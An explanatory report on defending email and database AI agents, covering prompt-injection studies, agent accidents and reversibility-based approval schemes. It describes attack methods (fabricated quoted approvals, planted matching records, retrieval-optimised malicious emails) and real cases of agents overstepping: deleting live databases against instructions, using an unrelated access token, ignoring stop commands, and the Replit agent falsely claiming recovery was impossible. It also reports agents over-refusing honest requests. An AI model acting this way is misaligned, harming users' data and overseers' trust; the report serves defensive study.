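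1. Below the request, it adds an invented earlier message from Michelle, saying that her assistant handles routine acknowledgements. Claude now treats the words as Michelle's own and offers to send the confirmation, but waits for her answer.
2. It makes the invented message vaguer, so that it covers "standard HR stuff". Claude replies that a formal audit record needs Michelle's personal approval.
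3. It has the invented Michelle mention training confirmations specifically, and adds that other department heads have already replied. Claude sends the confirmation in her name.

The sender of an email can type anything into the quoted message at the bottom. A person might notice that they never wrote it. A mail assistant could search Michelle's sent mail for the original, but the one in this test only had a tool for sending mail and was instructed not to ask the user before sending. The 96.7% success rate was therefore measured against an agent with almost no means of checking. An attacker also rarely gets to read the agent's answers between attempts.

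Even so, the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. Without any changes, 92.6% of the best emails also worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. All of these models are older than Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

The success criterion doesn't measure harm, and Michelle could correct a mistaken attendance record with a second email.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the attacker to rely on persuasion and not to invent any approval. One email about a conference says the user is busy, supplies the exact reply to send, and adds that this is "exactly the kind of thing an assistant should just handle". Such emails rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. They worked on GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of cases, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn against relying on that number because the attacker often invented an approval anyway.

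### Why no fixed rule gets every case right

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training can't remove this problem entirely. They borrow from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same flow of information can be right or wrong depending on who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts outside the email. If an employee asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it, the refund is fine if she has and wrong if she hasn't.
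2. An attacker can write any claim that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
3. When the agent has to decide, it may have no evidence that distinguishes the true claim from the false one.
4. If an agent receives exactly the same information in two situations, it must act with the same probability in both.

Suppose an agent can't tell a fraudulent refund request from an honest one, and accepts the unverified approval in either with probability p. It then pays the fraudulent refund with probability p and refuses the honest one with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Training can change p, but it can't reduce both error rates at once. An agent that never accepts an unverified approval avoids paying the fraudulent refunds but refuses every honest employee in this position. The same trade-off applies to defences that track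 where data came from if they stop outside text from influencing an action, because they also make the agent ignore genuine approvals.

The same reasoning applies when the email doesn't claim approval. A message might say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. A quick reply helps the user if that is true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely to manipulate the agent.

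Which error a company should prefer depends on how common fraud is and what each mistake costs, so the proof alone doesn't settle it. Let q be the share of these requests that are fraudulent, B the benefit of granting an honest one and L the loss from granting a fraudulent one. Accepting them all is worthwhile only if (1 − q)B is greater than qL, or equivalently if q is below B/(B + L). Suppose the furniture maker saves $5 of a clerk's time whenever its agent handles an honest request. If a fraudulent one costs $50 to put right, the agent can accept them all as long as fewer than one in 11 is fraudulent. If it costs an unrecoverable $50,000, the limit is about one in 10,000. An agent could therefore reasonably accept an email that asks for a new delivery date and reject an equally convincing one that asks for a new bank account.

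The third premise is the most open to question. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that such indistinguishable cases exist in every company, so the paper's title is a stronger claim than the proof supports. The theorem also doesn't show how common these requests are, so an agent could face the dilemma daily or almost never.

Simple rules can also prevent many mistakes without requiring the agent to determine whether a claim is true. In 100 further scenarios, an honest colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task, such as updating a tracker, and to send an outside company a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The drawback is that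 the user must also approve harmless external messages.

### Checking the claim through another channel

A clerk who receives new bank details by email can phone the supplier on the number already on file. If an agent waits for the result of that call, the honest request and the fraudulent one no longer look the same, and the theorem doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and also mention asking the user and using cryptography to prove who sent a message. But they argue that attackers can invent an unlimited number of situations, and each check covers only some of them.

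That reply is strong for a general assistant that can do almost anything in someone's mailbox. It is much weaker for the furniture maker's accounts-payable agent, because the company can list the few writes that could cost it serious money and require a check before each. A thief can invent any number of reasons why a supplier has changed banks, but they all lead to an edit of the same field. An honest supplier may have to wait a day for the call, but this usually does less harm than refusing the request.

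Agents rarely make such checks unprompted. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), an AI attacker posed as relatives, colleagues or officials in chats with agents that controlled simulated payment and messaging apps. The agents had tools for checking the attacker's story, for example by calling the relative. Across 11 models in the Chinese version of the test, the agents verified about 14.5% of the points they could have checked on average, and the best model verified 31.6%. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6, in 16.9% of tasks, but it verified only 13.8% of the points, so it seems to have relied on general caution.

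As the theorem predicts, cautious agents also refuse honest requests. GPT-5.4 was almost as hard to deceive as GPT-6, but in a separate test it refused 45% of honest requests, even though the contacts were real and would have confirmed them. With an extra safety instruction, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but it refused 55% of honest requests. He and colleagues also trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for verifying claims. The attack success rate fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the model refused only 5% of honest requests. It was still far from safe, but it shows that an agent that verifies claims can resist more attacks while still accepting most honest requests.

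The second channel also has to be independent of the attacker, because if the furniture maker's agent calls a number from the thief's email, it will reach the thief. At the hardest level of He and colleagues' test, an accomplice confirmed the lie when the agent enquired, which in some cases made the agent more confident. Attacks also succeeded much more often at the level where the agents could no longer reach anyone to confirm the story. The attacker also knew more about the victim at that level, however, so the missing channel may not explain the whole increase.

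Confirming who sent the message is not enough either. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) distinguishes three things that an agent has to establish: who is asking, whether the evidence supports what they say, and whether the user has permitted the action. In the paper's experiment, one agent had agreed to help another prepare a document, and the other then asked it to release the document outside the organisation, which the user hadn't approved. The first agent tried to do so in 43.3% of cases. This rose to 96.7% when the request added that the agent had already agreed to help and should follow through, although the earlier agreement was the same in both versions. The experiment used a small model with 4 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to larger ones, but the distinction still applies. If a thief breaks into the timber supplier's mailbox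 and sends false bank details, the email will still pass a check of the sender's address.

### Comparing a new account number with old records

An agent can also check a claim against the company's own files. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, published in April, saw an agent do this without anyone asking it to. They tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with access to its user's files, mail and programs, in simulated workplaces with 50 to 60 files each. They went through five designs for a malicious email before one worked consistently:

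1. Emails from trusted colleagues asked for passwords and keys. The agent flagged them immediately.
2. The emails used harmless names such as "processing references", but the values they contained still looked suspicious. The agent refused to use them.
3. An email from the team's treasurer asked for a change to a setting, with a realistic new value. The agent compared it with five other records, found that these all agreed with each other and not with the email, and flagged a probable business email fraud.
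4. The email pointed to a file in which the researchers had planted the false value. The agent noticed that this file disagreed with all the others and rejected it.
5. The researchers planted a false bank routing number in two sets of meeting notes, an audit trail, a list of payees and a casual reminder from the treasurer. All five sources agreed, and the agent accepted the number.

The third attack most resembles the timber supplier's email. The agent stopped it even though the message sounded routine and seemed to come from a colleague. Checking emails against existing records can therefore catch false claims that a filter on incoming mail would miss.

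The fifth attack requires much more than an email address, because the attacker has to write to several kinds of company record. That goes beyond the single channel that Wei and colleagues allow attackers in their benchmark. But a company can give outsiders this access by accident, and agreement among records is good evidence only if different people had to create them. If the furniture maker's agent files the bank details from every invoice it receives, a thief could send three fake invoices in spring and a change request in summer, and the agent would find three records that support the request.

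The comparison also fails for honest changes. When the real timber supplier moves to another bank, its email disagrees with all the furniture maker's records, just as the thief's does. Without new evidence, such as a phone call, the agent will either reject both emails because it trusts the old records or accept both because it trusts the supplier. For a new supplier, the furniture maker may have no old records to compare.

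A request for information gives the agent no new value to compare. In the finished benchmark, attempts to steal data from Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 65% of cases across email, web pages and instruction files combined. The same model never deleted files or forwarded passwords for an attacker. In the email scenarios alone, the agent completed the harmful action 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.6 and 75% with GPT-5.1. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose to 62.5% when it ran in a different agent program, Nanobot, so the software around the model also affects the result.

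The agent leaked more data when the emails used familiar names. In eight cases where the workplace files named the user's colleagues, it leaked all 40 of the secret values that the researchers had planted. When job titles replaced the names, it leaked 19. A request in the treasurer's name also succeeded where one in the chief financial officer's name failed, although the officer's request was vaguer, which may explain part of the difference. Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent gave more weight to whether the person would plausibly make the request than to the person's rank. If so, criminals who target agents may do better to imitate a colleague in accounts than the chief executives they usually choose.

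Sonnet 4.6 did have one firm limit. In the researchers' trials, it always refused to send data to addresses outside the workplace's known contacts, no matter how the email sounded.

### Getting the agent to read the email

In these tests, the agent always saw the malicious text. That is realistic for an agent that starts work whenever mail arrives. Other agents search a large mailbox for messages relevant to the user's question and read only the best matches, so an attacker's email also has to rank among those matches.

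Many of these searches use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system then retrieves the few stored messages whose lists are closest to the question's. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues planted malicious text in 11 standard document collections and asked ordinary questions. Malicious text that hadn't been specially prepared never appeared among the top five results.

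The researchers then placed a short string of tokens (words or word fragments), often about ten, in front of the malicious text. To find a good string, a program tried 5,000 random ones, measured how close each brought the text to the expected question, and made the tokens in the best fifth more likely in the next round. After 30 rounds, the text reached the top five nearly every time in most of the collections. A string cost as little as $0.21 to produce.

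Chang and colleagues also tested the complete attack on a mailbox from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are public. They wrote ten ordinary questions its owner might ask, such as how to confirm a deal with a broker, and planted one malicious email for each. When the email began with both the optimised string and the question, an agent using GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in 98% of trials, but ran a program to steal login keys in only 2%. In a system where several agents divided the work, the theft succeeded in 80% of trials, possibly because the agent that ran the program never saw the email the program came from.

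GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may obey such emails less often. The retrieval results depend on the search system instead. The attacker has to guess roughly what the user will ask and which embedding model the company uses, because a string made for one model often fails on another. Chang and colleagues didn't test systems that also search by keyword or use a second model to re-rank the results, and either might lower the email's ranking.

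The emails in this section are probably easier to get retrieved than the first result suggests. The text that never appeared in the top five was a command to ignore all other information, which had nothing to do with the questions. In most of the tests on the Enron mailbox, a malicious email that started with the user's question was retrieved every time. A false notice about a timber supplier's new bank account is already about the subject a finance manager would search for before paying the supplier.

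## Agents that deleted data without an attacker

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database that its user had told it to leave alone. Similar accidents followed in February and April 2026. No attacker was involved in any of them, so the damage depended only on the agent's mistake, its access, and what its users could undo. This makes the accidents useful for judging attacks. All three agents had been given written instructions that should have stopped them.

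### The Replit database that came back

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, whose agent builds and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language. After nine days, his app had a database of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission, and by SaaStr's count he had warned it eleven times in capital letters. On July 18 he announced on X that the agent had deleted the database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

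According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked". A model produces such an explanation afterwards from the conversation, as it produces any other text, so the explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

It is easier to establish why the agent was able to delete the data. Replit apps then used a single database for both testing and live customers, so an agent that needed to experiment on test data could also write to the real records. Lemkin hadn't realised this. The freeze existed only as text in the chat, and nothing in Replit enforced it. When he tried another freeze on July 20, the agent broke it within seconds, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

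The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore a database and that it had destroyed all earlier versions. He believed this at first, but on July 19 he wrote that "the rollback did work".

Anyone could have checked the agent's claim that the data could not be restored. Two months earlier, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Replit's database supplier, Neon, had explained that each checkpoint in a project's history covered the data as well as the code. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide also described rollback as reversing database changes. SaaStr attributes the false claim to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. The agent apparently made up an answer, which endangered the data more than the deletion did, because Neon typically kept the history for no more than seven days. If Lemkin had believed the answer for much longer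 than a week, the old versions could have expired, leaving no way to restore the data from them.

None of these accounts reports permanently lost records, though some recent work may have been lost because a rollback discards everything after the checkpoint. The Stack also doubts that the app counted as "production", since Lemkin had built it quickly to test Replit. The incident is therefore better evidence of how such a loss can happen than of how much it would harm a business.

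Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and limiting the agent to the test databases by default. Palmer (2025), the company's head of developer relations, wrote that by August 1 the agent could also read Replit's documentation. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

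PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. It kept its database on Railway, a hosting service. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted that database, and its founder described what happened the next day, before he knew whether he would get the data back. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a popular coding program, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and it went wrong in four steps:

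1. The agent found that some login details didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a way to do this and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live data.

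Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account. He blamed Railway for offering no way to limit a token. Railway disputes this. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Crane could have limited the token to one workspace, or to one project and environment. Abdelwahab also writes that the steps for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced the broadest token.

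Railway seems right that narrower tokens existed. But Crane still has a point, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict which projects a token can reach, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains could presumably still have deleted the site's database, so broad permissions can be hard to avoid even for a customer who reads all the options.

Railway customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard, the company's web page for managing projects, had 48 hours to cancel, but the same deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Google's two ways of deleting mail differ in much the same way. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so if the dashboard's delay had applied, he could have cancelled the deletion and lost almost nothing. This comparison isolates the effect of missing undo better than any other detail in the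 three accidents, because the agent's error and the permission would have been the same.

The ordinary backups didn't help either, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane's latest other copy was three months old. He restored that, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

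On Monday, April 27, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The data had survived all weekend, but Crane couldn't see or reach it. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used to restore it.

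PocketOS recovered its records, but the deletion had already disrupted its weekend. The company had been running on the three-month-old copy in the meantime, so someone presumably had to merge the new bookings with the recovered ones. Railway now also applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface, and it delays the deletion of backups too.

### How an agent lost the instruction to ask first

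Only the February accident involved a mailbox. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Wei and colleagues tested. She ran it on a Mac mini and could message it from her phone. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and ended her message with "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

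Yue wrote on X that the set-up had worked for weeks in a small test inbox (Goldman, 2026). Her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older parts of a conversation with a shorter version when the conversation becomes too long for the model's context. Yue says compaction removed her instruction. If so, the weeks of success were poor evidence that the set-up was safe, because the test inbox had never been large enough to cause the problem.

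Compaction doesn't fully explain why the agent acted, because an agent that has lost the instruction "don't act" still needs a reason to act, and Yue had asked only for suggestions. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, someone on X suspected that other instructions were telling the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find and hadn't worked that part out yet.

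Yue's screenshots show the agent planning to move everything older than February 15 to the trash unless it was on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. The agent kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there, as HackerNoon describes.

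The agent only needed to read Yue's mail to make suggestions, but it also had permission to delete messages. With read-only access, it could have done no more than write a bad list, even after her instruction was lost. Her approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the model's context, so nothing enforced it once that sentence was gone.

Accounts of the damage vary. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and HackerNoon reports that it trashed hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete mail. The commands in the screenshots search Gmail and refer to the trash, where Gmail keeps messages for 30 days. Yue could therefore probably have restored the emails, but none of these accounts establishes whether she permanently lost any.

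### Presumed and actual irreversibility

| Accident | Access the task needed | Access the agent had | Time until the data returned | Known permanent loss of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Test data | Test and live data | About a day | None reported |
| PocketOS | Staging environment | The whole Railway account | About three days | None reported |
| OpenClaw | Reading mail | Reading and trashing mail | Not reported | Not reported |

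Lemkin and Crane both thought for a time that they had lost their data permanently. Even when data can be recovered, believing it is gone can cause harm because people act on that belief. Crane's customers did a day of emergency work, most of which they could have avoided if Railway had answered promptly. The loss can also become permanent if people stop looking for a way to recover the data and the undo window closes.

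Whether a change can be reversed depends on what means exist to undo it and who controls them. Lemkin could have used the rollback all along, but he didn't know it was available. In Crane's case, only Railway had the means to undo the deletion, so it was irreversible for him until the company chose to help and found that it could.

Later customers couldn't count on the same help. In July 2026, a customer on one of Railway's cheaper plans complained that the company's own agent had wiped a live database by mistake (denseflux, in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*). An automated reply from Railway said the company couldn't restore data lost through users' actions, including actions its agent took for them. The reply recommended turning on backups, but the customer disputed that the plan included them.

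Another customer, docrocket-mad, had accidentally deleted a schema, a group of tables inside a database. After being told on the forum that nothing could be done without the customer's own backups, docrocket-mad cited the disaster backups from Abdelwahab's post and asked Railway's engineers to look into it (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The 48-hour delay presumably didn't apply, because the volume still existed and only its contents were gone. An undo feature that covers one way of deleting data may not cover another that destroys just as much.

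Crane's post had spread widely by the time Railway recovered his data. The publicity may have helped, though restoring a deleted volume may also be technically easier than reversing a change inside one. If companies make exceptional efforts for customers who attract attention, the best-known accidents will make deletions look more recoverable than they usually are.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and only some of the data could be recovered from backups. The model was much newer than Lemkin's and resisted prompt injection very well in Anthropic's tests, but resistance to attackers doesn't stop a model from confusing two databases.

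### What an attacker could do with the same access

The hosting service can't distinguish an attack from an accident. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's interface accepted the agent's request because the token was valid, exactly as it would have accepted one from an automated script. An injected email would therefore only need to make the agent send that one request. The PocketOS agent acted on its own mistaken diagnosis of a login problem, and an email could supply such a diagnosis. Anthropic's hygiene email similarly gave Claude a reason to delete mail in much the way Yue's agent did.

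An agent acting on a malicious email could delete data just as quickly. Nobody can step in during a nine-second deletion, and Yue couldn't stop a slower one by typing, even though she was watching. When an agent processes a mailbox at night with nobody watching, the company has to prevent an unwanted change or be able to reverse it.

However, these accidents don't show how likely an attack is to succeed. Neither Lemkin's agent nor Crane's was reading email from strangers. A model might also refuse an email telling it to search for a token and delete a volume because the request looks suspicious, whereas these agents were trying to finish their users' work. The three accidents don't give an accident rate either, since nobody has counted the agents with similar access that deleted nothing.

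In other respects the accidents probably understate the danger. An agent that makes a mistake damages whatever it happens to be working on, while an attacker can choose the most harmful change the agent is able to make, which often won't be a deletion. Crane noticed the missing database within minutes, but a changed account number in one supplier's record could go unnoticed until the furniture maker had paid a thief. Restoring the database to an earlier day would then also remove legitimate orders received since, and it wouldn't recover the money.

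An attacker can also copy the data before deleting it, and restoring a backup doesn't undo that.

None of the three agents tried to prevent recovery, but an attacker might. Replit now keeps a continuous history of each live database, for seven days by default. Users can shorten this to six hours or turn it off, and lengthening it later doesn't bring back history that has expired. If an agent can change that setting, an attacker could email it a request to shorten the history to six hours to save on storage, which is believable because Replit charges for the space. A second email the next day could ask for the harmful edit. If nobody noticed the edit within six hours, the company would need a separate backup to reverse it.

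An attacker can plan around a fixed undo window. If an agent deletes a volume on Railway at 6 pm on a Friday, the 48-hour window closes at 6 pm on Sunday, before the furniture maker's office reopens. The attacker could also have the agent report that everything is fine or that recovery is impossible. Replit's agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, even though no attacker was involved.

An attacker can damage only the copies that the agent's login can reach. Crane's token had enough access to delete the database and make its backups disappear from view, but it apparently couldn't reach Railway's offsite copies. A company that relies on backups therefore needs at least one that its agent has no permission to delete, and someone needs to know that this backup exists.

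## Which agent actions can be undone

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi proposed labeling each tool an AI agent can use by how reversible its calls are, so that software can check the label before a call goes through. Their scheme, Reversibility Classes, has five labels, from R0 for calls that change nothing to R4 for calls that nobody can undo.

### From R0 to R4

| Class | What recovery takes | Example at the furniture maker | Suggested rule for the agent |
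|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, as the call changes nothing | Looking up an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Editing a private draft after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Booking a courier with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Locking a clerk out of the supplier database | Ask every time |
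| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Emailing the price list to a competitor | Never act alone |

R1 keeps Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements for restoration, one of which is that nobody else has to help. If only an administrator can restore a supplier's old phone number, the edit belongs in R3, even though the number is just as recoverable.

A call takes the class of its worst effect, and a call to a tool the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. A company can move some writes into R1 by saving a copy first. The software must confirm that the copy exists before each call, and if the copy fails, the call keeps its original class. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure, because it wouldn't bring back the money or the secret.

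Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put the 333 tools that can't change anything in R0. Of the other 203, they put 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the worst class. More than half of the tools that can make changes are therefore in R4, although the count doesn't show how often agents use them.

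### Disagreements about the labels

Many MCP tools already carry hints from their developers about whether they only read data, can destroy data or reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for 481 tools and found that 118 (24.5%) didn't match their own labels. Some mismatches were unavoidable because the hints can't express that an action can be compensated. Others would lead a company that relied on the hints to skip an approval that the labels require (20 tools) or to ask for one that they don't (41 tools). Ten tools labelled R4 came with a hint that they only read data.

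However, the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with help from AI. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The review was hardly independent, because an AI system had proposed 139 of the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches.

The review's labels mostly matched the draft's at the extremes, for 28 of the 34 R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools in the sample. They differed more in the middle classes. Of the 31 tools that the draft labeled restorable, the review put only one in R1. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates the overall disagreement. If each class matched at the same rate across the whole registry, about 74% of the labels would agree. But a company most needs help with the middle classes, since most people already know that an action like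 looking up an order is safe.

Much of the disagreement concerned whether an outsider might see a change and who could reverse it. Experts can also disagree about what counts as a remedy. *Revisable by Design*, which sorts actions into four classes, treats a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending content to an outsider as irreversible. Each is right about some emails, since a correction deals well enough with a wrong delivery date but does nothing about a leaked price list. The agent uses the same tool to send both.

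Payments are hard to classify for a similar reason. *Revisable by Design* lists a settled financial transaction as irreversible, but an honest supplier would refund a duplicate payment. Sufi declined to rate two tools, both from the payment company Stripe, because he didn't have enough evidence about how they worked.

### Which attacks the check would have paused

To test whether their classes could help against attacks, Waghmare and Sufi checked where different rules would have made the agent pause and ask for approval in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, and τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks. Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the success to a particular action.

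| Rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approvals in 1,209 runs without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before the most severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

Once the agent has read any data, the session guard treats every later call that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In the main test, the list was empty, and opening a web page counted as a way to send data outside.

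All 11 of the guard's extra catches depend on not treating a web page visit as ordinary reading. Without that choice, the guard catches 18 of the 29, the same number as the simple rule about writes. The choice is sensible, because the SalesBleed attack leaked data through address lookups. But finer judgements about reversibility contributed little to the perfect score. An earlier version that required approval for every web visit also caught all 29, with only seven more approvals than the guard.

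The replay only counts how often the software would have asked for confirmation, so it doesn't show that anyone would have stopped the attacks. Waghmare and Sufi had hoped the guard would ask less often than the simple rule, but it didn't. One reason may be that only 31 of the 203 writing tools make restorable writes (R1), so a rule that lets those through still has to ask about nearly everything else.

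### The hundredth approval of the day

The guard would have required 1,904 approvals in 1,209 ordinary runs, or about 1.6 per run. Of the 770 runs in which the agent originally completed its task, only 119 would have finished without interruption. If the furniture maker's agent handled 200 emails a day and needed approval at the same rate, a clerk would get about 315 requests a day.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people handle requests to approve an agent's actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, and took about eight seconds per decision. At that pace, a clerk with about 300 actions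 to review each day would spend about 40 minutes on approvals.

That group approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions. The rate falls to 32% without one fairly harmless action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. But 35% also allowed the agent to permanently delete an old work timesheet. The participants had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. On the other hand, they had only 18 decisions to make, and each request described the action in plain language.

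Another group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule let the agent act freely, made it ask first or barred it from acting. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions it was asked about. Both groups completed most of the required actions, so the rules mainly reduced protection.

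People who see many more requests can do much worse. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the website Hyrax reports that when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had a reason to choose a test that people would find hard. Even so, the decline within a session is a bad sign for a clerk with 315 requests a day, who would pass 50 during the morning.

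*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

Attackers could also try to wear reviewers down, or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action, according to Google DeepMind work described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

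*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing the reviewer, in the approval request, whether the user could recover from the action. A clerk who reads "we can't get this payment back after Friday at 9 am" has a reason to slow down. However, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A request that shows a supplier's new account number doesn't help much unless it also shows that the number came from an unverified email.

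People may consider decisions more carefully when they face fewer, larger ones. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. If the furniture maker wants its clerk to consider ten requests a day properly, the agent has to make the other 305 changes without asking, and the company needs a way to undo them.

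### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a way to undo completed steps in database jobs that take too long to run as one transaction. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long job into small transactions and gives each one a compensating operation that can reverse its effects. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating operations for the completed steps.

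Suppose the furniture maker's agent handles the lodge's order by reserving the wood, booking a courier, charging a deposit and then emailing a confirmation. If the deposit fails, the software cancels the courier and then releases the wood. If something goes wrong after the deposit, a refund compensates for the payment. The email can't really be undone, so the designer should put it last, after every step that could fail. *Revisable by Design* likewise recommends postponing irreversible steps, because better planning by the agent can't remove the consequences of a step it has already taken.

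A saga helps less against fraud than against failures, because it undoes completed steps when a later one fails. A payment to a thief succeeds, so nothing triggers the refund until a person notices.

The design also has to specify who chooses the compensating action. In SagaLLM, a version for language models, the model chooses the operation and fills in its details. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* warns that the model can make up these details. After an attack, the malicious email may also still be in the context of the model that has to repair the damage. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the company's policy specify the compensating action alongside the permission for the original action. This is safer because the company chooses the remedy before the malicious email arrives.

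### CoAgent's saved copies

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, build each tool in three parts so that the information needed for undoing is there from the start:

1. Prepare saves everything that the undo will need. Before deleting a database, for example, it copies the database's structure and all its rows.
2. Execute makes the change.
3. Reverse is a script that can put back the earlier state without any further information.

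A model has to work out how to undo a deletion before carrying it out, because the deletion destroys the data that the undo would need.

Lyu and colleagues designed software for agents that work on the same system at once and could interfere with each other. The software ranks the agents when they start. If a higher-priority agent's change arrives late, the software reverses the conflicting changes of lower-priority agents, applies the late one, then reapplies the others in order. Across ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, the agents did almost as well as when they worked one at a time, and finished 1.4 times as fast. Without coordination, they passed only 13% of trials.

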